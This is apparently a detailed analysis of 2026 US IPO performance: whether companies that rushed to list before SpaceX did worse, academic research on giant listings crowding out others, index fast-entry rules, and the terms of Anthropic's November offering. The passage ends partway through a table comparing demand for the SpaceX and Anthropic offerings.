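A company deciding whether to list would learn more from the number and pricing of recent offerings of its own size than from the total raised. Dealogic's total rose by 58% overnight when Anthropic priced its shares, even though no other technology IPO was left on the autumn calendar. The total also omits failed offerings, such as those of Oura, SB Energy, Nscale, Aggreko and Holtec. Together, the five had hoped, or were expected, to raise about $12.4 billion, roughly the size of the banks' option on extra Anthropic shares. If all five had listed, Dealogic's total would have been less than 6%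 higher.

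## How the companies that listed just before SpaceX performed

Bloomberg gives a single figure as evidence that companies did not benefit from hurrying to list before SpaceX. The 14 "sizable" companies that listed in the US in the month before SpaceX's debut on 12 June had a weighted average loss of 9.5% by 31 August, according to the text in Advisor Perspectives. Larger offerings count for more in this average. Bloomberg did not name the companies or say how large an offering had to be to qualify as sizable, and it presumably measured the loss from their offer prices.

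### Which companies they were

Each company's place in the table is inferred from the weekly calendars in Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap*, which allow a close reconstruction of the group. Fifteen companies listed between 11 May and 11 June, excluding SPACs, offerings below $100 million and direct listings, in which a company starts trading without selling shares through banks.

| Company | Business | Week of | Raised at pricing | Offer price compared with middle of first range | Return from offer price at end of first week |
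|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras Systems | AI chips | 11 May | $5,550 million | +54% | +51% |
| Fervo Energy | Geothermal power | 11 May | $1,890 million | +20% | +52% |
| Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust | Data centre property | 11 May | $1,750 million | 0% | +1% |
| GMR Solutions | Ambulance services | 11 May | $479 million | −36% | −11% |
| EagleRock Land | Land in oil regions | 11 May | $320 million | 0% | +16% |
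| Lincoln International | Investment banking | 18 May | $421 million | +5% | +20% |
| INNIO | Gas engines | 1 June | $2,430 million | +6% | +19% |
| Quantinuum | Quantum computers | 1 June | $1,680 million | +26% | −6% |
| Applied Aerospace & Defense | Aerospace parts | 1 June | $650 million | +3% | −12% |
| Liftoff Mobile | Advertising software | 1 June | $437 million | +10% | +17% |
| Sunshine Silver | Silver mining | 1 June | $270 million | −10% | +4% |
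| Parabilis Medicines | Cancer drugs | 8 June | $670 million | +11% | +36% |
| ERock | Gas generators | 8 June | $600 million | 0% | −21% |
| WhiteHawk Minerals | Gas royalties | 8 June | $200 million | 0% | +5% |
| Forbright | Banking | 8 June | $142 million | −5% | 0% |

That is one company too many, and the extra one may be Forbright or the Blackstone trust. Forbright, the smallest, would drop out if Bloomberg counted only offerings above $150 million. Bloomberg left closed-end funds and blank-cheque companies out of its 2025 return figures, published in Advisor Perspectives' *IPO Performance Lags S&P 500* (2026). The trust was newly formed, and its market value at listing was no more than the money it had just raised, so Bloomberg may have treated it as a similar vehicle. Removing the trust gives each remaining company about a tenth more weight, while removing Forbright changes almost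 nothing.

Cerebras matters much more, because it raised nearly a third of the group's $17.5 billion. Its total rises to $6.4 billion with the over-allotment shares, which S&P Global includes. It only just falls within the month, as it started trading on 14 May, 29 days before SpaceX. That date follows from its share price. The shares closed their first day at $311 and lost about 10% on the second, according to Renaissance Capital's podcast *IPO Winners & Losers* (2026). That left them about 51% above the $185 offer price, which is where they stood on Friday 15 May, so that Friday was their second day of trading.

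Bloomberg's total of 14 companies is also evidence that it included Cerebras. Only ten of the 15 companies priced their shares after the week of 11 May, so Bloomberg must have counted at least four of the five that priced that week. It had no obvious reason to leave out Cerebras, the largest of the five.

### How one company can decide the average

Suppose thirteen companies each raise $0.5 billion and their shares rise 10%, while a fourteenth raises $6.4 billion and its shares fall 30%. The simple average, which counts every company equally, is a gain of 7.1%. But investors have made $0.65 billion on the thirteen and lost $1.92 billion on the fourteenth. Overall, they have lost $1.27 billion of the $12.9 billion they paid, so the average weighted by the amount raised is a loss of 9.8%.

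Those numbers are invented, but something similar happened early in 2025. The year's first ten sizable IPOs gained modestly on a simple average but lost 5.1% on a weighted one, according to Renaissance Capital. The largest of the ten, the gas exporter Venture Global, was 34% below its offer price, which left its buyers down $595 million.

The weighted average measures how investors did as a group. The simple average is more useful to a company that wants to know how a typical listing went, but Bloomberg did not give one for the 14.

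If the other companies had broken even, a fall of about 30% in Cerebras shares would have caused the whole 9.5% loss. By late June, Cerebras had lost its early gains and was trading near its offer price, 杨 reported, citing Bloomberg data. Investors had valued it very highly, at more than 100 times its expected annual sales after the first day of trading, according to Renaissance Capital's podcast.

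Cerebras was probably not the only large listing to fall. According to 杨, six of the year's ten largest offerings were below their offer prices at the end of August. SpaceX was above its offer price, and SK Hynix had been a few days earlier. Five of the 15 companies in the table raised more than $1.6 billion each. If all five were among the ten largest offerings, and SK Hynix was still above its offer price, at least three of the five were below theirs.

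### The date of measurement

At the end of each company's first week of trading, the 15 companies were up 25% on average, weighted by the amounts in the table. Without Cerebras, the weighted gain was 13%. The simple average for all 15 was a gain of 11%. If the loss Bloomberg reported is right, the group went from a large gain to a loss in less than three months.

The answer would have changed again a few days after Bloomberg published. In the week to 4 September, Fervo's shares rose 23% after it won a large contract with Google, and Cerebras's rose 17.3%, according to Renaissance Capital. These two rises alone would have cut the group's loss from 9.5% to about 1.5% if both shares had started the week near their offer prices, or to about 4% if both had started it 30% below them. The group's loss is a weak basis for a general warning about hurrying, because two companies can move it by six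 to eight points in a week.

Returns on new listings as a whole also fell, though over a longer period. In late June the weighted average return on the year's US IPOs, excluding SPACs, was nearly 16%, about twice the gain in the S&P 500. By 31 August the average return had fallen to 5.6%. By mid-November the year's ten largest offerings had lost 20.5% on average, according to a *Financial Times* calculation cited in Stenlund's *Börsnoteringarna har slutat i fiasko* (2026).

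The November figure is not directly comparable with the other two because it covers only ten companies and is almost certainly a simple average. SpaceX raised more than the other nine combined, and its shares had traded around their offer price for much of the previous month, so a weighted average could reach minus 20.5% only if the other nine had lost more than half their value. Still, a loss that large was unusual. In each of the previous four years, investors who bought the ten largest US IPOs had a gain at year-end, even in 2022, when the S&P 500 fell 19.4%.

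Stenlund attributes the bad year partly to the large supply of new shares and bonds and partly to the high valuations of AI companies. Both would have hurt companies that listed in July as well as those that listed in May.

### Comparison with other groups

The table shows several other returns for about the same date. The fourth row is calculated from the prices in Renaissance Capital's *Recently Priced IPOs*, for offerings of at least $100 million, excluding SK Hynix.

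| Group | Return to late August 2026 | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 companies | −9.5%, weighted | Presumably offer prices, May and June |
| All US IPOs of 2026 | +5.6%, weighted | Presumably offer prices, from January |
| The 16 IPOs of $1 billion or more | +4.2%, weighted | Presumably offer prices, from January |
| 15 companies that listed from 30 June to 20 August | +20%, weighted; +24%, simple | Offer prices, July and August for most |
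| S&P 500 | +13% | Start of the year |
| Nasdaq 100 | +17% | Start of the year |

The comparison with the stock indexes makes the 14 companies look worse than it should, because the indexes made most of their gains before these companies listed. The S&P 500 was already up 10.0% for the year on 14 May and 11.4% on 4 June, according to Renaissance Capital. From those dates to the end of August it rose only another 1% to 3%. A fair comparison puts the 14 companies around 12 percentage points behind the S&P 500, about half the gap in the table.

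New listings also trail the index in many ordinary years, so some lag would be expected even without SpaceX. US IPOs of 2025 gained a weighted average of 13.9%, compared with 16% for the S&P 500. Reuters' *SpaceX debut draws a crowd* (2026) found that an S&P 500 fund would have been a better purchase than about three-quarters of the 50 highest-valued IPOs of the past five years.

The two averages for 2026 IPOs are poor comparisons for a different reason. SpaceX and SK Hynix raised about 70% of the year's IPO money up to then, so the averages mostly reflect those two companies. SpaceX was up less than 5%, and SK Hynix was up 3.4% in late August. For the overall average to reach 5.6%, the other companies must have averaged more than that, even with the 14 included. Most other new listings had evidently done well, which supports Bloomberg's claim.

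The gain among companies that listed after SpaceX was 20%, about 30 points better than the result for those that listed before it. On its face, this is good evidence for waiting to list, and it does not depend on SpaceX's own shares.

Much of the gap disappears once the companies are sorted by industry. Six of the 15 later companies were developing drugs, and they raised 23% of the group's money. The 15 earlier companies included one drug developer, Parabilis, which raised 4% of that group's money. Investors were paying high prices for biotech that summer, and drug developers made four of August's five largest offerings, according to Renaissance Capital's *August IPO Market Update* (2026). Without the drug developers, the later group's weighted gain falls to 13%, all of it from Bending Spoons, an Italian owner of digital businesses such as AOL, whose shares were up 40%. The other eight companies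 were flat.

Cerebras, Fervo, the Blackstone trust, INNIO and ERock, which all depend on AI or its electricity needs, raised 70% of the earlier group's money. Three of the companies that listed after SpaceX were in roughly comparable businesses: the data centre operator Csquare, the nuclear company Standard Nuclear and ITG, which designs broadband and utility networks. Their weighted average loss was 8%, close to the 9.5% loss of the companies that listed before SpaceX. Listing later did not seem to help them, though three hand-picked companies are weak evidence.

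### Whether these companies hurried

The companies that raised most of the money in what Bloomberg called "hurried entries" had a deadline besides SpaceX's listing. Under the rule on the age of accounts, a company listing after 14 May could no longer rely on figures to 31 December 2025 and had to add first-quarter accounts. Memorial Day on 25 May would have delayed it further. Five of the 15 companies, with 57% of the money, listed in the week of 11 May. After that week, only one sizable company, Lincoln International, listed before June. The podcast's presenters had predicted this lull and called it seasonal, because companies were updating their accounts.

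SpaceX filed publicly the week after those five listed, according to Renaissance Capital. The press had already been expecting a June listing, so the five could have planned around it. The presenters instead expected the strong debut of Cerebras to encourage SpaceX to move faster. They also said companies had a reason to hurry other than SpaceX, since investors feared that the war with Iran, or bad news on trade or inflation, could close the IPO window.

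The nine companies that listed in June fit Bloomberg's description better. Seven companies opened roadshows in the short week after Memorial Day, when SpaceX's plans were public (Renaissance Capital, 2026). Two of them, the insurer Safepoint and WhiteHawk, failed to complete their offerings the next week, though WhiteHawk completed its offering a week later. On 7 June Smith wondered whether investors would have "attention (or capital) to spare" for the last companies to list before SpaceX. A week later Renaissance Capital reported that Parabilis's shares had jumped on their debut but that ERock, WhiteHawk and Forbright had met little demand.

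Early returns were also lower in June. The nine companies that listed that month had gained a weighted average of 7% by the end of their first weeks, compared with 38% for the six that listed in May. SpaceX may have drawn buyers away from them. But chip stocks also sold off in the first week of June, when the S&P 500 fell 2.6% and Renaissance Capital's index of recent IPOs fell 5.3%.

If the June companies did badly because they listed so close to SpaceX, that would be a reason to avoid only the last two weeks before a giant IPO, rather than any date before it. Bloomberg's average cannot be used to test even this narrower claim, because more than half its weight comes from companies that listed about a month before SpaceX.

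### What the sellers got

If a company's share price falls after its IPO, the buyers lose money. The company already has the money it raised, and it raised more if it sold the shares at a high price.

Cerebras first proposed a price of $115 to $125 a share but sold at $185. On the 30 million shares in the basic offering, that raised $1.95 billion more than the midpoint of the first range would have. Quantinuum is an even clearer example of an offering that went well for the seller but not for its buyers. It had planned to raise about $1.0 billion by selling 21.1 million shares at $45 to $50. According to Renaissance Capital's *Quantum computer developer Quantinuum prices further upsized IPO at $60* (2026), it sold 28 million at $60 and raised $1.7 billion. By the end of the week, its shares were 6% below the offer price.

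The 15 companies' share sales brought in about $2.6 billion more in total than if the same number of shares had sold at the middle of each company's first price range. If Bloomberg's 9.5% loss applies to the whole group, buyers had lost about $1.7 billion by the end of August. If they had paid the middle of each range, they would have gained about 6% at the same August share prices. In that sense, the loss reflects the high prices sellers got in May and June, especially at Cerebras.

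GMR priced its shares 36% below the middle of its range, so it received about $270 million less for them than it would have at the midpoint. The shares still fell 11% in the first week. The podcast's presenters blamed GMR's slow growth and heavy debt.

Existing owners sold all 90 million shares in INNIO's IPO, according to Renaissance Capital's *INNIO Holding prices upsized US IPO at $27* (2026), so the company received none of the proceeds. Energy Connects' *Power Equipment Firm Innio Rises 23% After $2.43 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that the $2.43 billion went to the private equity firm Advent and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign fund.

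Cerebras's first-day share price suggests that it could have charged even more. Finance researchers call the first-day gain on the shares sold "money left on the table", because it goes to the buyers instead of the issuer. *Money Left on the Table in IPOs*, from the University of Florida, gives the example of the insurer Allstate, which sold 68.5 million shares in 1993. The shares rose by $2.375 each on the first day, so the offering left $163 million on the table. By the same method, the Cerebras offering left about $3.8 billion. But its shares were back near $185 by late June, so the first-day price was a poor guide to what investors would pay later.

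Bloomberg's figure of a 9.5% loss is measured from the offer prices. The 15 companies closed their first days of trading a weighted average of 32% above those prices, so investors who bought at the first-day close lost about 31% on average.

The issuers were still partly exposed to the later fall in their share prices. Cerebras sold only about a tenth of the company, and its founders, employees and early investors still held most of the rest, initially under lock-up. A lower share price also makes it more expensive to raise money again. But the value of their holdings would probably have fallen even without the IPO, and the company would have had $5.55 billion less in the bank.

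### A comparison that would isolate the effect of hurrying

A fair test would compare companies that listed before SpaceX with companies that waited, matching each pair by industry, size and valuation. All of them would have to have been ready to list in May 2026, with the SEC's review of their drafts mostly complete. The University of Florida's *Long run returns on IPOs* similarly pairs each new listing with an older listed company of similar market value and ratio of book value to market value. It measures returns from the first closing price, which excludes the first-day jump. The SpaceX test would also need to measure returns over the same number of trading days after each listing and subtract the return on the company's industry over those days.

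Even well-matched pairs of companies would leave some selection bias. Companies that can list early may be stronger than those that wait, or they may be hurrying because their sales are about to slow. The best evidence would come from companies that missed the window for reasons outside their control, such as a late round of SEC comments. Probably only a few companies do so in any one month, too few for a reliable average when a single company's shares can rise 135%, as those of the gene-editing company Scribe Therapeutics had by late August.

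The companies' own results are better measured by how much they raised and at what valuation. This measure should include companies that waited and then failed to list, which share returns leave out because they have no share price. INNIO and its partner Aggreko can be roughly compared, since both supply power equipment to data centres. INNIO's owners sold shares at the top of their price range in early June, while Aggreko's owners were still waiting in December. The two companies differ in many ways, and Aggreko may yet get a good price, but INNIO's owners had little reason to regret going early.

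## Research on whether large listings draw money away from others

Finance researchers have studied whether a giant listing harms the offerings around it, an effect they call crowding out. The share prices of a few companies that listed before SpaceX cannot show whether this happens, but the researchers used much larger samples, mostly from outside the US. Their studies usually measure the effect on companies that are already listed, because those have daily share prices. They provide less evidence about companies still trying to list, such as Oura and Nscale.

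### How crowding out could work

Funds that buy IPOs have limited cash, so a fund that plans a large order for Anthropic may refuse smaller offerings for weeks beforehand. If this is what holds back small offerings, they should struggle in every industry that relies on the same funds. They should also recover soon after Anthropic prices its shares, because banks fill only part of most orders and the unspent money becomes available overnight. There is some evidence that available money limits share sales. *Capital Inflows, Equity Issuance Activity, and Corporate Investment* (Calomiris, Larrain and Schmukler, 2018) found that companies in emerging markets, especially large and highly valued ones, issue more shares when foreign money flows in.

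Analysts and bankers have limited time as well as limited cash to place. A shortage of time should hurt small and unfamiliar companies most, and only while the largest company is marketing its shares. *Good IPOs Draw in Bad*, a 2008 paper by Naveen Khanna, Thomas Noe and Ramana Sonti, models a related shortage, that of bank staff skilled enough to judge whether a company is fit to list. In the model, when many good companies want to list at once, banks screen less carefully and weaker companies get through. This fits a boom better than autumn 2026, when investors were turning companies away.

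Investors may also sell stocks that resemble the newcomer. Someone who owns CoreWeave and then buys Anthropic has increased a bet on AI, and may want to hold both only at a lower price. A simple model gives the change in the price of an existing stock as:

change in price = −(risk aversion × number of new shares × covariance with the newcomer)

Covariance measures how strongly two stocks move together. AI stocks should therefore fall the most when Anthropic lists, food stocks should fall much less, and stocks that tend to rise when AI stocks fall should gain.

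Index funds hold almost no spare cash, so when an index adds a stock, they buy it by selling a little of every other stock in the index. These sales should be small and fall on dates that investors know in advance.

A listing can also hurt rivals by giving the newly listed company money to compete for their customers. In that case, weak companies in the same industry should lose the most.

A large listing can also help other companies. Investors learn what others will pay for a certain kind of business, and owners of similar private companies may list after a good debut. A bad debut should have the opposite effect. According to a Bloomberg column of 12 June, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI needed SpaceX's shares to do well for weeks, because investors who lose money on one IPO bargain harder over the next. For AI companies, the benefit of a good debut can offset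 the selling of similar stocks, so it is hard to measure either effect separately.

### Evidence from emerging markets

*Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (Braun and Larrain, 2009) tests whether stocks similar to a newly listed one fall. It uses 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets between 1989 and 2002. Each raised more than $20 million and was the only one of that size in its country that month. For each IPO, Braun and Larrain sorted the country's listed companies into up to 17 industries and compared the industries' returns in the same month. This removed the effect of anything that moved the whole market, including the good conditions that may have persuaded the new company to list.

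A company has no share price before it lists, so nobody can observe its covariance with other stocks. Braun and Larrain used the covariances between US industries instead. They assumed, for example, that if machinery and steel shares move together in the US, a machinery IPO in Taiwan would be a close substitute for Taiwanese steel shares.

In the month of the IPO, the industries most similar to the newly listed company lagged their market by 0.51%, while the least similar beat it by 0.15%. The two groups performed equally the following month, so the earlier gap did not reverse, as it would have if investors had been short of cash for only a few weeks. The result also held when the company's own industry was excluded, so competition for customers does not explain it.

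The timing of the gap is not entirely clear. A gap of 0.44 percentage points already existed in the month before the IPO. It was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was not clearly distinguishable from the gap in the IPO month either. The market as a whole fell by an average of 0.3% when a company listed, which was also too small a drop to distinguish from chance.

The effect was strongest for large IPOs and in countries where foreigners could buy few of the shares. The table shows how much further an industry's share prices fell if its covariance with the newcomer was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between industries. The subgroup figures are approximate because they apply the full sample's standard deviation to each group's result.

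| Group of IPOs | Extra fall in similar industries | Clearly different from zero |
|---|---|---|
| All 254 | 0.40% | Yes |
| Smallest third, relative to the local market | 0.27% | No |
| Middle third | 0.30% | No |
| Largest third | 0.66% | Yes |
| Markets most open to foreigners | 0.43% | No |
| Markets least open to foreigners | 0.87% | Yes |
| Developed markets, in a separate sample | None (a rise of 0.08%) | No |

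### Evidence from China's bans on new listings

Falling prices around an IPO do not prove that the IPO caused the fall. Owners like to sell when their industry is overpriced, and prices in an overpriced industry may fall whether or not any company lists. Researchers therefore look for cases where listings start or stop for reasons unrelated to any one company.

China's securities regulator has several times suspended all IPOs without warning, usually in the hope of steadying the stock market. *Competitive effects of IPOs* (Packer and Spiegel, 2020) studied the suspensions that began in 2008, 2012 and 2015, which lasted between 156 and 438 days. When the regulator announced them, 158 companies had approval and were waiting to list. Packer and Spiegel knew these companies' industries, so they could check whether listed companies that faced more competition from them gained more on the next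 trading day.

A one standard deviation increase in the queue's size relative to a listed company's industry added about 0.24 percentage points to that company's one-day return. A similar increase in covariance with the industries in the queue added about 0.43 points. Less profitable companies also gained more from the suspensions, as one would expect if the newcomers had threatened to take their business.

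The 0.43 figure probably overstates the usual effect, because covariances varied much more in 2015 than in 2008 or 2012. The same estimate implies an effect of about 0.11 points with the 2008 spread and 0.03 points with the 2012 spread. The measured benefit to similar stocks therefore depends heavily on a few companies with extreme values.

The suspensions did not reliably lift the whole market. Listed companies' shares rose 4.5% on average on the first trading day after the 2008 announcement, but fell 0.2% in 2012 and 5.3% in 2015. Investors may have taken a suspension as a sign that the regulator was worried. Earlier work that Packer and Spiegel cite found that large Chinese IPOs lowered the market, with larger ones lowering it more, but that suspensions did not raise it.

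Research on competition for customers is mixed. According to Packer and Spiegel's review, a study of more than 2,000 IPOs from 1989 to 2000 found no harm to rivals. In 2010, Hsu, Reed and Rocholl focused on large IPOs and found that rivals' share prices fell around the listing and their business results worsened afterwards. When a company withdrew its IPO, its rivals' shares rose.

Other research from China found that growth and innovation declined at companies that had to wait to list, probably because of uncertainty and missed opportunities. Oura's owners chose to wait, so the harm to Oura may be smaller.

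### How far these findings apply to the US

Braun and Larrain thought a single IPO probably could not noticeably move other stocks in a market as deep as that of the US. They used Google's 2004 IPO as a benchmark, which raised $1.67 billion, or about 0.01% of the value of US stocks. Anthropic's $81 billion IPO was about ten times as large relative to the market. It equaled 0.11% of the value of US stocks, which the research firm Yardeni put at $75.6 trillion shortly before SpaceX listed, according to Stocktwits.

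The average IPO in the emerging-market study raised 0.25% of its local market's value. Relative to its own market, Anthropic's was a little under half that size. If the effect is proportional to the size of the issue, as in the simple model, the 0.66-point gap between the least and most similar industries would be about 0.28 points for Anthropic.

Even that may be too high for the US, because investors all over the world can buy US shares. The estimated effect was half as large in the markets most open to foreigners as in the least open ones, although the estimate for the open markets was very imprecise. The study found no effect in developed markets, but that test included no offering close to the size of Anthropic's, so it shows only that ordinary IPOs in large markets do little to other stocks.

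The studies also leave out later share sales. Anthropic sold only about 7.5% of its shares in the IPO. Earlier research that Braun and Larrain cite found that the share prices of recently listed companies fall when their lock-ups expire. In June, Goldman Sachs warned that these later sales would make it harder for the market to absorb new shares in 2027.

### Why listings come in waves

Studies of US listings over several decades give more support to the idea that one successful listing encourages others. Michelle Lowry and William Schwert studied US IPOs from 1960 to 1997 in *IPO Market Cycles* (2002) and found that more companies filed to list after periods of large first-day gains. The main reason was that good news about what investors would pay emerged while earlier companies were marketing their shares, which raised those companies' first-day gains and led others to file soon afterwards.

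Companies that haven't yet filed usually need months to prepare, so even a very successful debut brings few new listings within weeks. A company that has already filed can react much faster. By October, SB Energy was waiting to see how investors received Anthropic, the kind of learning Lowry and Schwert described.

Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained the waves differently in *Rational IPO Waves* (2005). In their model, owners of private companies wait to list until conditions are good, and many list at about the same time because they see the same conditions. A wave can begin when investors accept lower future returns, expect higher profits, or become less certain how profitable new companies will be. Greater uncertainty can raise the price of a young company because its possible gains are much larger than its possible losses. Pástor and Veronesi found that IPO waves tend to follow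 strong market returns and precede weak ones.

In this model, new listings can stop suddenly even without a very large competing listing. If interest rates rise or investors expect less profit from AI, many owners decide to wait at the same time. This closely resembles the autumn of 2026, when companies in several industries postponed their listings within a few weeks of each other.

Jay Ritter found in 1991 that shares from 1,526 US IPOs between 1975 and 1984 returned about 34% in the three years after their first day of trading, compared with about 62% for similar listed companies. Young companies that listed in busy years did particularly badly. Ritter thought companies had taken advantage of investors who were too optimistic about certain industries. The 9.5% loss on the 14 companies that listed before SpaceX could have the same cause, since most of the money they raised went into AI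 and power. Both Ritter's result and that loss could have occurred without a giant IPO drawing money away from other listings.

Most work published in 2026 was forecasts by investment firms. In March, Stanford (2026) asked in *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class* whether giant listings would leave enough money for other venture-backed companies. The investment adviser Cambridge Associates warned that they could draw capital away from other new issues. Both warnings are plausible, but they came before the year's giant listings, so neither was based on a measured effect.

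Before SpaceX listed, Deutsche Bank's strategists reviewed past IPO waves and the academic research. According to the June Bloomberg column, they concluded that market conditions affect IPOs much more than IPOs affect the market. Stocks usually did well during a wave and worse some time after it, though a wave could last a long time. The strategists still estimated that the largest IPOs, taken alone, could lower the US market by about 1%.

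### Index funds and the early-entry rules

A newly listed company used to wait months before joining the main indexes. Nasdaq (2026) shortened that wait on 1 May for the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on its exchange. A new company that ranks among the 40 largest can now join after 15 trading days. Nasdaq checks its rank after the seventh day and announces the result on the tenth.

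Nasdaq also limited how much of a new company index funds must buy. The company's value in the index can be at most three times the value of its free float, the shares that the public can trade. In Nasdaq's example, a company worth $1 trillion has a free float of 6%, or $60 billion. It would count as $180 billion in the index, which was about 1% of the index in March. Index funds with $600 billion in total would buy $6 billion of its shares, a tenth of the free float.

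SpaceX joined the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, about a week after listing, according to 金融界's *Anthropic上市后被动买盘规模或超190亿美元* (2026). It entered the Nasdaq-100 less than a month after listing. Anthropic takes longer to join because its early entry fell close to the indexes' regular December reviews. Before Anthropic listed, Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 11 December as its likely date for joining the Russell 1000. On 3 December, Anthropic's tenth trading day, Nasdaq announced that it would join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December.

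The S&P 500 has by far the strictest rules of these indexes. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered changing them for very large companies but decided in June not to. Newly listed companies must wait 12 months and meet profit and free-float tests, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Funds that track the S&P 500 therefore will not have to buy Anthropic before November 2027.

JPMorgan's Min Moon expects Nasdaq-100 funds to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic shares, according to 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026). Market estimates in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) are about half that, at roughly $6 billion.

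Nasdaq's method supports the higher estimate. Anthropic sold 980 million shares, worth $119 billion at the 3 December closing price of $121.04 reported in MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Three times that is $356 billion, or about 2% of the index at its March value. Funds tracking the index hold more than $800 billion, so they would buy roughly $16 billion of Anthropic shares. The other companies in the index have probably gained value since March, which would bring the figure closer to $12 billion.

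To raise $12 billion, the funds would have to sell about 1.5% of their other holdings, an amount equal to less than 0.1% of the total value of the companies in the index. In *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), the fund manager Vanguard also expected little initial effect on most diversified index funds.

This selling by index funds cannot have taken money directly from the autumn's IPO candidates, because none of them was in an index and the funds had no reason to sell until Anthropic joined one. The early-entry rules could still have affected those candidates indirectly, since a hedge fund that knows index funds must soon buy Anthropic has a reason to save more cash for Anthropic's IPO. But when the index funds buy, they pay the IPO's investors, who can spend that money on other offerings.

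### What $81 billion of new shares could do to other stocks

The effect on other stocks depends mainly on how readily investors buy when prices fall. Suppose the US market is worth $75.6 trillion, Yardeni's June figure, and buyers raise the whole $81 billion by selling other US stocks. Suppose also that neither Anthropic nor the owners who sold put the money back into shares, that no one adjusted in advance, and that every other stock falls by the same percentage.

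If investors are very price-sensitive, a 1% fall in prices might make them want 20% more shares. The 0.11% increase in supply would then lower prices by only about 0.0055%. Other stocks would lose about $4 billion in total, too little for anyone to notice.

Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen reached a very different estimate in their 2021 paper on the "inelastic markets hypothesis". They argued that many funds must keep a fixed share of their money in stocks and so barely respond to prices. They estimated that investors want only about 0.2% more shares when prices fall by 1%, so each dollar that enters or leaves the stock market changes its value by about five dollars. Economists dispute that the effect is so large, but the figure is useful as a high estimate.

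| Assumption | Loss in value of other US stocks | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Very price-sensitive buyers | $4 billion | 0.005% |
| Gabaix and Koijen's estimate, all the money from other US stocks | $405 billion | 0.54% |
| The same, with half the money from cash, bonds or abroad | $203 billion | 0.27% |
| Deutsche Bank's estimate for the largest IPOs | About $756 billion | About 1% |

Even a 0.54% fall in the market would not explain why companies postponed their listings. It would have reduced Oura's $2.1 billion offering by about $11 million, while investors reportedly valued Nscale at roughly half of what its managers wanted. Stocks of companies like Anthropic could fall further, but if a fifth of the market bore the entire $405 billion loss, those stocks would drop by 2.7%, still far less than Nscale's shortfall.

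The assumption that no other money enters the market is also restrictive. In June, Goldman Sachs expected companies to issue $1.1 trillion of shares in 2026 and buy back $1.3 trillion. At that pace, buybacks return as much cash to investors in just over three weeks as Anthropic's IPO raised.

The calculation assumes that investors can move money freely between ordinary stocks and IPOs. If only certain funds buy IPOs, and their managers cannot quickly sell other holdings, Anthropic's offering is very large relative to the money available. It raised more than all other US IPOs of 2026 combined, excluding SpaceX's and SK Hynix's. There could therefore be a serious shortage of IPO money even if the wider market hardly moves. Studies of listed stocks cannot rule this out, because their data don't include the orders that funds decline to place.

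### Earlier giant listings

Facebook raised $16 billion in May 2012, and its shares lost nearly a third of their value within three weeks. Hardly any other companies listed in the US until late June. The travel site Kayak put off its roadshow, then listed in July, and its shares rose by more than a quarter on the first day. If Facebook had only used up investors' cash, the market should have started to recover soon after the shares were sold. The long pause fits better with investors becoming wary after a bad debut. But Europe's debt crisis was also frightening investors that May, and it could have stopped new listings by itself.

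Alibaba listed in September 2014, and its shares rose 38% on the first day. The bank Citizens Financial raised $3 billion the following week, but had to price its shares below its planned range. Other companies kept listing that autumn, and 2014 became the busiest year for US IPOs since 2000. Alibaba's offering did not prevent other large ones, though the market was strong. Citizens' low price could reflect investors having less cash after Alibaba, or doubts about a bank whose owner, Royal Bank of Scotland, had to sell.

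Saudi Aramco's IPO in December 2019 took place in conditions closer to those in the emerging-market study. It first raised $25.6 billion, about 5% of the value of the Saudi stock market at the time, mostly from Saudi and other Gulf investors. Relative to its market, the IPO was almost 50 times as large as Anthropic's. Saudi share prices had fallen that autumn, and traders partly blamed investors selling other shares to buy Aramco, although an attack on the country's oil plants in September had also hurt confidence. Still, the hospital group Dr. Sulaiman Al Habib raised about $700 million within three months.

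## Anthropic's listing and the market in the weeks around it

Anthropic opened its roadshow on 10 November, three trading days after technology shares had their worst day in a year. It still sold more shares than it had first offered, at a higher price. The offering was that autumn's most direct test of whether a giant IPO takes money from others, but interest rates, an election result and doubts about AI spending were also moving share prices at the same time.

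### The terms of the offering

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. At the top of that range it would have raised $64.35 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave the same share count and price range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Guidance Reaches $78 or More as Filed Range Holds* (2026) reported that the company was by then telling investors to expect at least $78. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83, for a total of $81.34 billion.

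Most of the increase came from selling more shares. The 155 million added shares brought in $12.9 billion, and the extra $5 a share on the original 825 million brought in another $4.1 billion.

Anthropic sold all the added shares itself. The selling shareholders kept their offering at 23.6 million shares, worth $1.75 billion at the middle of the price range. That is the amount the seven founders were selling, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026).

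The banks used their over-allotment option almost immediately, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that they had bought all 147 million extra shares. This brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees. Existing owners supplied 2% of the shares, compared with 73% in Oura's planned offering. If Dealogic counts the extra shares, its total for US IPOs in 2026 will rise to about $235 billion.

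At the same time, seven technology companies bought 313 million shares privately at $83 each, for $26.0 billion. They were the cloud providers Google and Microsoft, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Nvidia, and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC. The Class N shares they bought carry no votes, but generally convert into ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. Investors paid $119.5 billion in all.

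The private placement probably took little money from other IPOs, because companies like those that took part rarely buy shares in new insurers or ring makers. But they could have used the $26 billion to buy back their own shares, which would have put cash into other investors' hands. Nvidia had also financed Nscale and SB Energy, so its investment in Anthropic did not replace its support for smaller AI companies.

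### Demand compared with SpaceX's

Anthropic's offering was about 8% larger than SpaceX's, both at pricing and with the over-allotment shares.

| | SpaceX, June | Anthropic, November |
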